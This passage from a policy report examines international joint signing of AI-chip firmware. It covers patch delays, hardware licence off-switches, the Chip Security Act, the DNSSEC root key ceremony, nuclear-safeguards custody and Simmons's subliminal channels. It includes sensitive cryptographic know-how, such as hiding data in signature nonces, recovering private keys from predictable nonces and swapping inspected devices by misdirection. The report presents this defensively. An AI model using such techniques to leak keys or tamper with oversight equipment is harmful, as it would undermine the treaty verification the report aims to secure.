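An international body could replace the owner as the second signer, but the cloud company would then lose its check unless designers added a third signature. Caliptra also expects a single owner, so the approvers would have to produce one signature jointly, or designers would have to rewrite the boot code to count several. Setting the owner fuses is optional, and whoever sets them chooses the second authority, so inspectors would want to watch that step at the factory. Caliptra's attestation reports identify the owner's key, which the approvers could use to check the chips later. The chip's designer also decides how much of the accelerator's other firmware must pass the same signature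 check.

Neither signature protects against a flaw that the vendor built into the silicon or the read-only code. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips, which destroys them. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 0.1% had been altered, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000.

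### Adding the chipmaker to the flexHEG process

If the chipmaker joined the four approving states as a fifth signer in Petrie and Aarne's *k*-of-*n* update process, no signer would have a veto at *k* = 4. The chipmaker and any three states could pass a ruleset over the fourth state's objection, and the four states could install firmware that the chipmaker had never seen. Setting *k* = 5 would restore every veto, but even a minor patch would then need all five signatures.

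The chip should instead check separately that the chipmaker has signed and that enough approvers have signed for this kind of update. Petrie and Aarne's design goals are compatible with this, since they allow different types of update to require approval from different stakeholders and to depend on other conditions.

### An urgent patch, hour by hour

Joint signatures cause the most delay when a flaw needs fixing quickly. Suppose a researcher finds in June 2035 that an outsider can take control of a chip by sending it a malformed message. The flaw is in the code that manages network connections, and any three of the body's four approvers must approve changes to that code. The times below are invented but fairly optimistic.

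| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the flaw to the chipmaker. |
| 5 | The chipmaker reproduces it and warns the four approvers. |
| 20 | The chipmaker finishes testing a patch and sends the approvers the source code and the compiled file. |
| 23 | American, Chinese and EU engineers compile the source and get an identical file. The bloc's engineers get a different one. |
| 26 | The bloc's engineers find that they used an older compiler, and now get the same file. |
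| 38 | The EU and the bloc finish their reviews and sign. |
| 43 | The United States signs. China asks for another day. |
| 44 | The chipmaker adds its signature and publishes the patch. |

Working alone, the chipmaker could have published the patch at hour 20, so joint approval adds a day. It also means that for 39 hours, four governments know how to break into one another's data centres. The chipmaker could wait to warn them until the patch is ready, which would cut this to 24 hours, but their reviewers would then start unprepared. The last party to sign holds a fully signed patch before anyone else and could protect its own chips first, so it should have to publish the patch for everyone at once.

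If the flaw were in the rule-checking code, all four approvers would have to sign, and China's extra day would push the release to about hour 68. China might have good reasons for asking for it, but it might also be exploiting the flaw.

An emergency rule could let the chipmaker issue a patch on its own, which would stop working after 72 hours unless the approvers signed it. This seems a reasonable trade-off for the network code, but 72 hours is too long for the rule-checking code. In that time, a hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, as Ansari explains, a general-purpose model trained with more computation than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

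If that code had a flaw, operators could disconnect the affected chips or pause large training runs while the approvers reviewed the patch. This would be expensive, but no one would have to trust unreviewed code.

### Off-switches that firmware cannot override

Petrie's design avoids some of this dependence on firmware. It places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature before adding to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

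Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control.

The public keys for checking licences are part of the circuit, so the chipmaker cannot replace them with a firmware update. If an international body held the matching private keys, the chipmaker could still sign a dishonest version of the rule-checking code, but the body could stop the chips once it found out. The licence-checking blocks do not check rulesets and cannot detect whether a training run is too large.

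Fixed keys would also prevent the international body from removing a stolen key or adding a new member's key on chips already sold. If someone destroyed all the private keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys.

The volume of licences makes that last suggestion harder to carry out than it sounds. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. No official could consider them individually, so each approver would need machines that signed automatically around the clock. Keys on such machines are easier to attack than a governance key that signs a few rulesets a year. The approvers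 should therefore use separate keys for licences and rulesets.

### The chipmakers' objections and the Chip Security Act

Nobody has yet asked Nvidia to share its signing authority with foreign governments. The nearest test of the industry's attitude is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, originally planned to require tracking chips' locations and preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed, according to Reuters. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the bill Foster and seven other lawmakers introduced in May 2025 would make companies build location verification into their chips before export.

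The start-up lock proved harder to legislate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves performance throttling to a later study. That ban could be a problem for a system in which expired rulesets lock chips, unless Congress accepted the treaty's own procedure as due process.

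A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement: within a year of the law's enactment, the commerce secretary must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the company can remove the evidence before the auditors arrive. If the secretary chose a firmware mechanism, the result would resemble the first of the four arrangements, with the chipmaker signing alone and a single government giving the instructions.

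The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters reply that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, and that no one can prove the technology works at worldwide scale before any of it is deployed. Foster has also said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

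On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Nvidia now presents the tool as a way to combat smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) noted that a year earlier the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 processors, about half a percent of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Politics may have influenced the timing of the announcement, since CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia's chief executive was about to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached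 China.

Congress may soon settle the matter. The Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three such bills, and the full text could appear within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

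Shared signing would raise harder objections than the dispute over tracking, because it concerns who controls a chip rather than what the chip reports. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give attackers a single target. This is a serious argument against a master key held by one government, but a weaker one against joint signatures, because the chipmaker's own key is already a single target. Anyone who stole that key today could sign firmware that disabled the company's chips, whereas under a joint rule the thief would also need the approvers' signatures.

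Trade secrets and cost are harder problems. Approvers cannot review a patch without seeing the source code, and no chipmaker will want four governments reading all of its firmware. An open guarantee processor would reduce how much code they had to see, because only its code would need their approval for rule changes. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could bear cost increases of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to comply with regulation, and 20% with high-level support. They give no comparable figure for slower patches, which may matter more to a cloud company.

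### Several chipmakers, some of them Chinese

If the only chipmaker involved were American, joint signatures would give the United States an extra veto and China nothing similar. Each government would have influence over the companies on its territory if several chipmakers took part. Washington could order Nvidia not to sign an update, and Beijing could do the same with Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips.

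This is more balanced, but it could leave chips in different countries under different limits. Suppose all four approvers sign a lower training limit, Nvidia signs the firmware needed to apply it, and Huawei reports a technical problem and delays for two months. The new limit would then apply to chips in America, while many in China remained under the old one. The approvers could make the update take effect only once every chipmaker had signed, but then any one company, or its government, could delay it for all the others. Having the old version expire on the same date everywhere would be safer, because a chipmaker that delayed would put its own customers' chips at risk of a lockdown.

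Reviewing the code would also take much more work. If five chipmakers each issued one update a month, every approver would have to examine 60 updates a year, written for five different designs. The designs might count operations differently. A chip that recorded two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation could perform twice as many 8-bit operations before reaching the same limit, and its maker would have little reason to correct this.

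The approvers could avoid much of this by requiring every chip to include the same open-design guarantee processor, with firmware that the body signs and no chipmaker can change alone. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing this processor would take 10–40 person-years, and that an outside group could develop a complete flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. They also discuss retrofitting the hardware, which could be especially important in countries that may not buy Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese engineers could inspect the open design, which might ease China's suspicion of American chips.

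A flaw in a common processor would affect every maker's chips at once. The process would also still depend on the chipmakers, because each would have to connect the processor correctly to its own accelerator and build it as designed. Outsiders would probably find this hardest to check in a factory on a rival's territory.

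## Generating and using the keys in public: the internet root key ceremony

Even an honest factory can only build in the public keys that the approvers supply, so each approver needs evidence that the others' keys are genuine and that nobody has kept an unauthorized copy of a private key. A key ceremony can provide this evidence. It is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important key. The internet's naming system has a well-documented key ceremony.

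The Domain Name System turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers detect forged answers. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a directory of the servers responsible for .org, .jp and every other top-level name. The American company Verisign signs this directory with working keys that it replaces every three months, and a single root key signs the working keys. Resolvers, the computers that look up names, store the public half of the root key and can check everything else from there. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate, under the name IANA. The root zone has been signed since 2010 (Arends 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*).

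### What the trusted community representatives hold

IANA relies on 21 volunteers called trusted community representatives. They come from the internet's technical community, take part as individuals and represent no government. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), they must have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, and no contract binds them to perform their duties. They have two kinds of role:

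| Role | Number | What each person holds | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 7 at each of two sites | A physical key to a safe deposit box containing activation cards | 3 from that site, to activate a signing device |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 in all | A smartcard with one share of the key that encrypts the backups | 5, to unlock a backup |

None of the recovery holders has any part of the signing key. IANA keeps the hardware security modules that contain the whole key, along with the encrypted backups, in its own safes. Five recovery holders who met in secret could not sign anything, because they would have no backup to unlock. In a threshold signature scheme, by contrast, each holder uses a share of the key to do part of the signing.

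The representatives have no veto either. If too few officers can attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes on camera. If neither site is accessible, staff may generate a temporary root key on a device elsewhere. The representatives mainly make secret misuse difficult, because staff who bypassed them would have to explain drilled locks and opened bags.

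The work is light but inconvenient. Under *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, officers travel to one or two ceremonies a year, undergo background checks every five years and keep their passports and any visas valid. Recovery holders attend far less often but must prove each year that they still have their cards.

### A signing ceremony in order

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the 62nd in August 2026. A signing ceremony needs at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of two safes, three crypto officers and a technician. It goes roughly as follows:

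1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it wants signed, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. IANA writes a script for the day.
2. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, because nobody may be there alone. One controller opens the safe containing the hardware security modules. Another opens the safe containing the deposit boxes, and neither controller may serve both safes.
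3. Each officer opens a deposit box, which takes the officer's key and a second key that the administrator holds. Inside are smartcards in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, which shows whether anyone has opened it.
4. Three officers' cards go into the hardware security module, one at a time. The officers must stay for as long as it is active.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's file. A Verisign representative, in the room or on a loudspeaker, reads out the file's hash so that everyone can compare it with the one on the screen. Alternatively, the software can check the file against the previous request.
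6. The device signs the keys. Staff copy the signatures onto portable media, deactivate the device, seal the equipment and cards in bags and return them to the safes.

The cards rely little on their PIN for protection, since IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly lists it as 11223344 for every card. Physical custody and publicity protect them instead. IANA broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the scripts, logs and photographs, and outside auditors review its controls. According to IANA (2026), the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions in the handling of the root key.

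One ceremony normally produces signatures for a whole quarter. IANA divides the quarter into nine periods of about ten days, each with its own signature, valid for 21 days. Because the validity periods overlap, a short delay in publishing one signature does no harm. IANA must hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins. In the earlier example, the approvers extended version 7 of the ruleset six days before it expired. To meet IANA's standard, they would have had to sign by 27 February.

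Creating a root key follows a similar script. One device generates the key, and the administrator announces its fingerprint to the witnesses. Staff then make encrypted backups, load the key onto the site's other devices and send backups to the second site. The couriers should not travel together, and on arrival they all check the bags. If anyone loses track of a backup on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it.

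### A postponed switch, a jammed safe and a pandemic

In 2017, ICANN postponed the first replacement of the root key to 2018, citing new data that a significant number of resolvers were not ready. IANA had generated the new key in 2016, but resolvers that failed to pick up the new public key would have started rejecting genuine answers after the switch. The old key still worked, and IANA's procedure allows it to delay or reverse a change at any point before it revokes the old key. The eventual switch did not disrupt name lookups for billions of users, according to CircleID's *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (2019).

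On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff at the California site could not open one of the safes. IANA's head, Kim Davies, explained in a comment on Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) that staff had already flagged its lock for maintenance. Davies said in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the ceremony might move to Virginia, where IANA had a complete replica of the site. Instead a locksmith drilled out the lock (The Register, 2020), and the ceremony took place four days late. IANA (2020) later wrote that it had worried the representatives might have to fly home before the work was finished, with no date for another attempt.

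The delay was harmless because the new signatures were not needed until 1 April. If a jammed safe had held up the extension of version 7 by four days, the approvers would have had two days left.

Two months later, pandemic travel restrictions made it impossible to assemble enough officers. The officers for the California site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, according to Domain Incite. IANA had raised the possibility of using their credentials in their absence, either by collecting their keys in advance or by drilling open the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

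IANA chose to collect the keys. It moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California, close to its staff, and different ICANN employees looked after the officers' credentials. Only seven people attended in person, and the representatives took part by video, as ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) describes. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that IANA would not need another one that year.

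The compromise worked for the internet but would suit rival states badly. According to its change log, IANA updated its own policy to cover additional signatures on 7 April, 16 days before the ceremony. Governments would not let an operator change the rules so easily. Signing lifetime extensions far ahead is also riskier for them, since an approver that changed its mind could not take its signature back. IANA's current policy is to store such signatures itself and release them only as they come due. The approvers would have to agree on whom to trust with this.

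The next replacement of the root key took longer than planned. IANA generated a key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware had reached the end of its life. It generated another on new devices a year later, and that key first appeared in the root zone in January 2025. By the time of the switch, more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had adopted it, according to ICANN.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, although it was still assessing reports of effects on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. IANA is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

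AI chips could use the same kind of overlap, accepting both old and new keys for a time. Resolvers that update automatically also wait 30 days before trusting a new key, which gives the operator time to react if a thief has added it. On an AI chip, this delay would protect an honest owner, who would pass a warning on to the chip, but it would do little against an owner who was working with the thief and could block the warning.

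### What states would have to change

IANA chose the single device that generates the root key. The device must meet a US federal security standard, and the backups' encryption must comply with US National Security Agency rules. China is very unlikely to accept the same arrangement for a governance key. Witnesses can confirm the new key's fingerprint, but they cannot tell from it whether the key was truly random or whether the device leaked a copy. A government that could predict the device's random numbers could calculate the private key.

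Each delegation should therefore bring its own devices and its own source of randomness. If each delegation signs separately, one that chose a bad device would put only its own vote at risk. The other approvers would still want to know that the device numbered everything it signed and that no copy of the key existed outside it.

**Shared key generation.** Parties that share one key should create it through distributed key generation. Nobody can then predict the key as long as at least one party's contribution is random and secret. In the arrangement suggested earlier, this would happen inside the European Union's delegation, whose five offices share one key. If the four approvers chose a single shared key instead, their delegations would follow the same steps together.

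The script must also include the protocol's procedure for rejecting a bad contribution. IANA's ceremony has no such step, because the representatives contribute nothing to the key.

IANA backs up the root key by loading it onto several devices. Copying an approver's key this way would defeat the numbering of its signatures. Each approver should instead have a separate spare key, which chips would accept only for replacing the approver's main key.

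**Absent delegations.** IANA can drill open a deposit box when an officer cannot attend. If the host of an international ceremony could drill open an absent delegation's safe, it could cast that delegation's vote. States need a way to proceed without using an absent state's key.

### A worked ceremony for four approvers

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union and the bloc of other states meet in 2030 to create the keys for the first governed chips. They agreed on the script and the checking software a month in advance and have jointly inspected the signing devices. Each approver brings a main set and a spare set of devices. Each set has one device, except the EU's, which have one for each of its five offices.

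| Step | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chair calls the roll. | All four delegations are present. | Adjourn for 30 days, then apply the absence rule. |
| 2. Each delegation hashes the script and software on its own laptop and reads out the result. | The four hashes are identical. | Find the difference before anyone unpacks a device. |
| 3. Each delegation unpacks its devices in front of the others. | Bag and serial numbers match the inspection record. | Set the device aside and use an inspected replacement. |
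| 4. Each approver generates a main key and a spare key. The EU's offices generate theirs jointly. | Every EU office confirms that the values it received match the published commitments. | The accused office publishes a correct value within an hour, or the others drop its contribution. If two offices fail, the EU starts again. |
| 5. Each delegation supplies a random number, and every new key signs all four numbers. | All four laptops verify every signature. | Reject that key only. Its owner generates another. |
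| 6. Each delegation compiles the list of public keys and quorum rules. | The four lists have the same hash. | Compare the lists line by line and repeat. |
| 7. The delegations draw three test chips by lot and load the list. | The chips accept a test ruleset with all four signatures. They reject it with three, or after someone changes one character. | Do not send the list to any factory. |
| 8. The delegations seal their devices, exchange logs and footage, and go home. | The logs match, and every device arrives with its seals intact. | Treat the affected key as compromised and repeat steps 3 to 7 for it. |

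Step 5 proves each delegation controls the private key matching its public key. Because every delegation contributes to the message, nobody could have prepared the signature beforehand. Step 4 assumes the EU has a signature scheme that supports shared key generation. Until quantum-resistant versions of such schemes mature, the EU could generate an ordinary key on one device, as the others do.

The factories should receive the list only after step 8. This follows IANA's rule that a new root key cannot enter use until all its backups have arrived safely.

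The absence rule depends on whether the approvers are creating their first keys or replacing old ones. If China stays away from the first ceremony, the other three should either wait or start with a list of three keys and new quorum rules they have agreed among themselves. China could join later through a change to the list. The three should not keep the original rules and leave a place open for China, because no update that needed all four signatures could pass.

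An absence from a later ceremony would usually only cause a delay, because the old keys would keep working, but theft is an exception. Suppose someone steals the EU's main key in 2033 and the United States refuses to help replace it. If all four approvers had to sign for a replacement, the thief could keep voting until the United States took part. A broken device would be worse, because the EU could not sign to approve the new one.

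Chips could instead accept a new EU key if it is signed by the EU's spare key and any two of the other three approvers. The United States could not then block the replacement alone, but it would keep all its voting power because the number of votes and the quorum rules would stay the same. The EU would have to store the spare well away from the main key. Anyone who stole the spare and had the support of two other approvers could take over the EU's vote.

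Once the keys exist, the approvers can sign a ruleset without meeting. Each can hold its own recorded session at home, which is especially useful for urgent repairs. IANA expects to hold an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after announcing it, and the approvers in the earlier example would have released their patch by then. But a recording of one session cannot prove that no other session took place, so the approvers would still have to rely on the numbering inside one another's devices to reveal a secret signature.

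## Trusting equipment in a rival's hands: nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

Once the four approvers take their signing devices home, each depends on the numbering inside machines that its rivals own and guard. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because their cameras, seals and sensors sit on the territory of the governments they are checking.

### The host and the monitor

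Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia worked for nearly two decades on how to trust equipment in a rival's hands. Suppose two countries ban nuclear tests, and one of them, the monitor, places an earthquake sensor on the soil of the other, the host. The monitor needs to know that the host has not faked the readings, and the host needs to know that the sensor sends only readings and is not also spying. Ordinary encryption would protect the monitor but prevent the host from seeing what the sensor was sending.

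*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example of authenticating a message without keeping it secret. The sensor takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if the zeros are there. A host that forges an encrypted message without knowing the key has about one chance in 65,536 of producing the zeros.

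If the sensor and the monitor share one secret key, the host cannot have that key while it is in use, because the same key encrypts and decrypts messages, so the host could forge them. The monitor therefore hands over each key after the message has left, when the host can check what the sensor sent but can no longer stop it. Public-key cryptography removes this delay. The sensor encrypts with a private key, and the host receives the matching public key in advance, so it can read every message before passing it on but cannot forge one.

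This still leaves the host exposed to the monitor. A monitor that kept a copy of the sensor's private key could invent evidence of a nuclear test, and a guilty host could dismiss real evidence by claiming that this had happened. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solves this by chaining together two or more authentication channels. Each party supplies one channel and has to trust only its own.

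| Arrangement | When the host can read a message | Who could forge one |
|---|---|---|
| One shared secret key | After it has left | The monitor |
| A private key in the sensor, a public key for the host | Before it leaves | The monitor, if it kept a copy of the private key |
| A chain with one channel from each party | Before it leaves | Only all the parties together |

The chain also lets an outside arbiter rely on the data, because no party can discredit it alone. If a host published its own key and claimed that anyone could have forged the evidence, the claim would fail because a forger would also have needed the monitor's key. The same reasoning applies to a chip that requires all four approvers' signatures.

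### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found that a sensor could send the monitor hidden information even when the host could read every message. If two different private keys match the sensor's public key, the sensor can encrypt the same reading in two ways, and both versions decrypt to exactly what the host expects. A monitor that knows both private keys can see which one the sensor used, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

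Simmons later said the discovery came from a 1970s plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles. The United States would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a sealed unit in each silo would report whether a missile was there without revealing which silo it was. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten bits hidden in a unit's report would have been enough to identify its silo and show the Soviet Union where to aim. Some of the historical details are disputed, though not the mathematics.

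Modern signatures have room for much longer messages, because the signer picks a random nonce each time. Simmons demonstrated this with the ElGamal signature scheme, and it works the same way with Schnorr signatures. In the earlier toy example, a signer with the private key 7 used the nonce 4, received the challenge 2 and produced *z* = 7. Anyone who knows the private key can recover the nonce:

*r* = *z* − *cs* = 7 − 2 × 7 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11.

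If the signer chose 4 as a hidden message, the receiver now has it, while everyone else sees an ordinary signature. With full-size numbers, the hidden message can be nearly 32 bytes long.

Governed AI chips would have almost exactly the problem Simmons described. Suppose 100,000 American-designed chips in a Chinese data centre each sign an hourly report of their firmware version for the other approvers, and the designer has kept copies of the keys that sign these reports. If each report hid 32 bytes, the chips could together secretly send out about 77 megabytes a day. Stealing a one-terabyte AI model this way would take about 36 years, but an encryption key would fit in a single report.

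The main danger with a governance key is that the signing device leaks the key. If the device's maker can predict its nonces, the maker can compute the private key from one published signature. In the toy example, a maker who knows that the nonce is 4 can solve 7 = 4 + 2*s* modulo 11 to get the private key, 7. An approver that bought its signing device from a foreign company could lose its vote this way without anyone touching the device.

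One remedy is for the device's owner to supply part of the nonce. The device picks a number *r*₁ and reveals the point *R*₁ = *r*₁*G*. The owner then gives it a random number *r*₂, and the device signs with the nonce *r*₁ + *r*₂. The owner checks that:

*R* = *R*₁ + *r*₂*G*

The device has to commit to its part before it receives the owner's, so it cannot choose the total, and a maker who does not know *r*₂ cannot predict the total. The device could still leak a little information by failing to complete some signatures, so the owner should investigate repeated failures. ML-DSA would need a different protocol because its signers routinely discard attempts, so a dishonest device could pick the attempt it wanted without raising suspicion.

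### Who has the device last?

A valid signature shows which device produced a message, but not whether the device works as its designers claim. In *Authentication in Arms Control*, Tolk (2015) treats checking the data and checking the equipment as separate tasks. Checking the equipment is awkward because each side wants to be the last to examine it in private, in case the other side tampers with it afterwards.

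MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this for instruments that inspect nuclear warheads. The three worked at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The two sides design the instrument together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
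2. The host privately checks several identical copies to make sure they will not reveal its secrets.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
4. The monitor takes its copy apart at home.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection.
6. They use it.

The host is the last to examine the working copy in private, but it cannot know in advance which copy the monitor will choose.

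The approvers could use the same procedure before the 2030 key ceremony. Suppose China builds ten signing devices to an agreed open design. The other three approvers draw one for use, take three apart and seal the remaining six as spares. If Chinese engineers had secretly altered two of the ten so that they could sign without numbering the result, the chance that one entered use while the other escaped the teardown would be about 13%. The chance that the teardown exposed at least one would be 53%. Altering more or fewer than two would make the engineers less likely to succeed. These figures assume that the examiners would recognise an alteration, which is much easier if the design is simple and public.

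The approvers would have to do all this before they created any keys. The designs that MacArthur and colleagues recommend contain no secret keys, so the monitor can examine everything. A signing device has to contain a secret key, and once it does, its owner cannot let anyone else open it. From then on, the other approvers have to rely on seals and the device's counter.

Drawing devices at random is also easier to cheat than it sounds. For *Defining the Questions*, Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and drew on research into stage magic. A host could swap a chosen device during a fire alarm, a medical emergency or the arrival of a birthday cake, because people often miss a change when their attention is elsewhere. The host could also steer the choice, because inspectors under time pressure tend to take whichever device is easiest to reach and may not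 notice if they are then handed a different one. The approvers could draw serial numbers from a drum rather than let anyone point at a device, and immediately put each chosen device in a sealed enclosure.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that even honest selection can be cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes, and that its practical side is poorly understood.

### How the IAEA keeps custody of its equipment

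The IAEA mostly uses a simpler arrangement, in which the inspecting side designs, builds and checks the equipment and the host can then examine it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes the system around 2011, when the agency maintained about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites. The agency tests unattended monitors at its headquarters for at least 90 days, about as long as they run between visits. An independent body looks for weaknesses in the monitors and seals. Cameras authenticate and encrypt images inside their housing, before the data reach any cable that the host could tamper with. Many send the images to Vienna, where technicians also receive nightly reports on whether remote equipment is working.

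Seals protect the equipment and the nuclear material when nobody is watching. The most common seal is a metal cap, and the IAEA checks about 20,000 of them a year. Inspectors bring each cap back to headquarters and compare the random scratches and smears of solder inside it with earlier images. An electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records every time someone opens the loop. The seal erases its cryptographic keys if someone opens its housing.

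None of these seals can keep anyone out, and evidence of tampering would not be enough to protect a signing device, as with the enclosures of governed chips. A thief who broke the seal could sign a ruleset long before an inspector noticed, so the device has to erase its key when someone opens it, as the electronic seal does. Ordinary seals are better suited to the spare blank devices, which contain nothing worth stealing and can be left untouched for months.

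The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with a plant's operator, a national authority or Euratom, the European body that oversees nuclear materials in the EU. Sharing saves money and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the conditions. A deputy director general must approve each arrangement, and experts must look for weaknesses in the equipment as the partners will use it. The equipment stays under an IAEA seal or a common seal, and the partner may not open it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA must approve and install every software patch.

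The IAEA has to treat each partner as a potential adversary with the resources of a state. Partners often ask why the agency does not trust them, and Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would let them alter the equipment or the data. The agency assumes that the adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and keys, can practise on a copy and can make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures. The approvers should plan for the same threat, since each of them would be a potential adversary of this kind.

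Common seals would work for signing devices too, but the rule on patches would not, because none of the four governments is neutral. All four would have to compile each patch, compare the results and watch each other install it. A design like that of a newer IAEA camera could make joint visits less frequent. The camera's sensitive electronics sit in a sealed core, and outsiders can replace the other parts without putting the data at risk. If signing devices had a similar core, an approver could replace a broken power supply without calling in the other three governments.

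The approvers could also borrow a rule from the IAEA, which does not share its measurements until the operator has declared how much material it has. Otherwise the operator could adjust its declaration to take advantage of measurement errors. In 2009 the agency introduced an automated system that releases data only after receiving the declaration. Likewise, before inspectors read the counter on an approver's device, the approver could declare how many signatures the device had made. The two numbers should match exactly, so even a difference of one would need an explanation.

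### Signed data from test-ban stations

Simmons's sensors had one host and one monitor, but a worldwide test ban has many of both. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a global network of stations that detect vibrations in the ground and oceans and sample the air for radioactive material. A 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for monitoring by many states. With a shared secret key, every government able to check the data could also have forged it.

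Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how this worked in practice. They do not name the organisation, but its stations and their political purpose match the test-ban network. The project began in 1999 and had to satisfy governments that did not trust one another. Each station signs its data as close to the sensor as possible. To bring a station into the system:

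1. A team at the station generates its key pair.
2. If the team is satisfied with the process, its members sign a message containing the public key and send it to a central office.
3. Officers there check the signatures and other evidence that the team was really at the station.
4. If at least *m* of the *n* officers approve, a server issues a certificate linking the key to the station.

The designers considered threshold signatures for the certificates but rejected them. Researchers had found that in some existing schemes, two participants could forge a signature regardless of the quorum. There was also no practical threshold version of the US signature standard, which several governments preferred because it could not also be used to encrypt messages. The present objections to threshold ML-DSA are very similar.

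Crawford and Chadwick describe the *m*-of-*n* rule as administrative rather than technical. The server signed certificates by itself once enough officers had approved, so someone who took control of it could presumably have skipped the approvals. AI chips that count the approvers' signatures themselves would not have this weakness.

The stations also accept signed commands, including a command to create a new key. A station that had not yet received the latest list of revoked certificates might carry out a command from an officer whose certificate was on it. The designers planned to require more than one person to send the same command, but had not implemented this when Crawford and Chadwick wrote in the early 2000s. They could tolerate this partly because data from a single compromised station would probably conflict with data from stations using different techniques. A chip has no other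 source to check a false ruleset against, so its multiple-signature requirement has to work from the first day.

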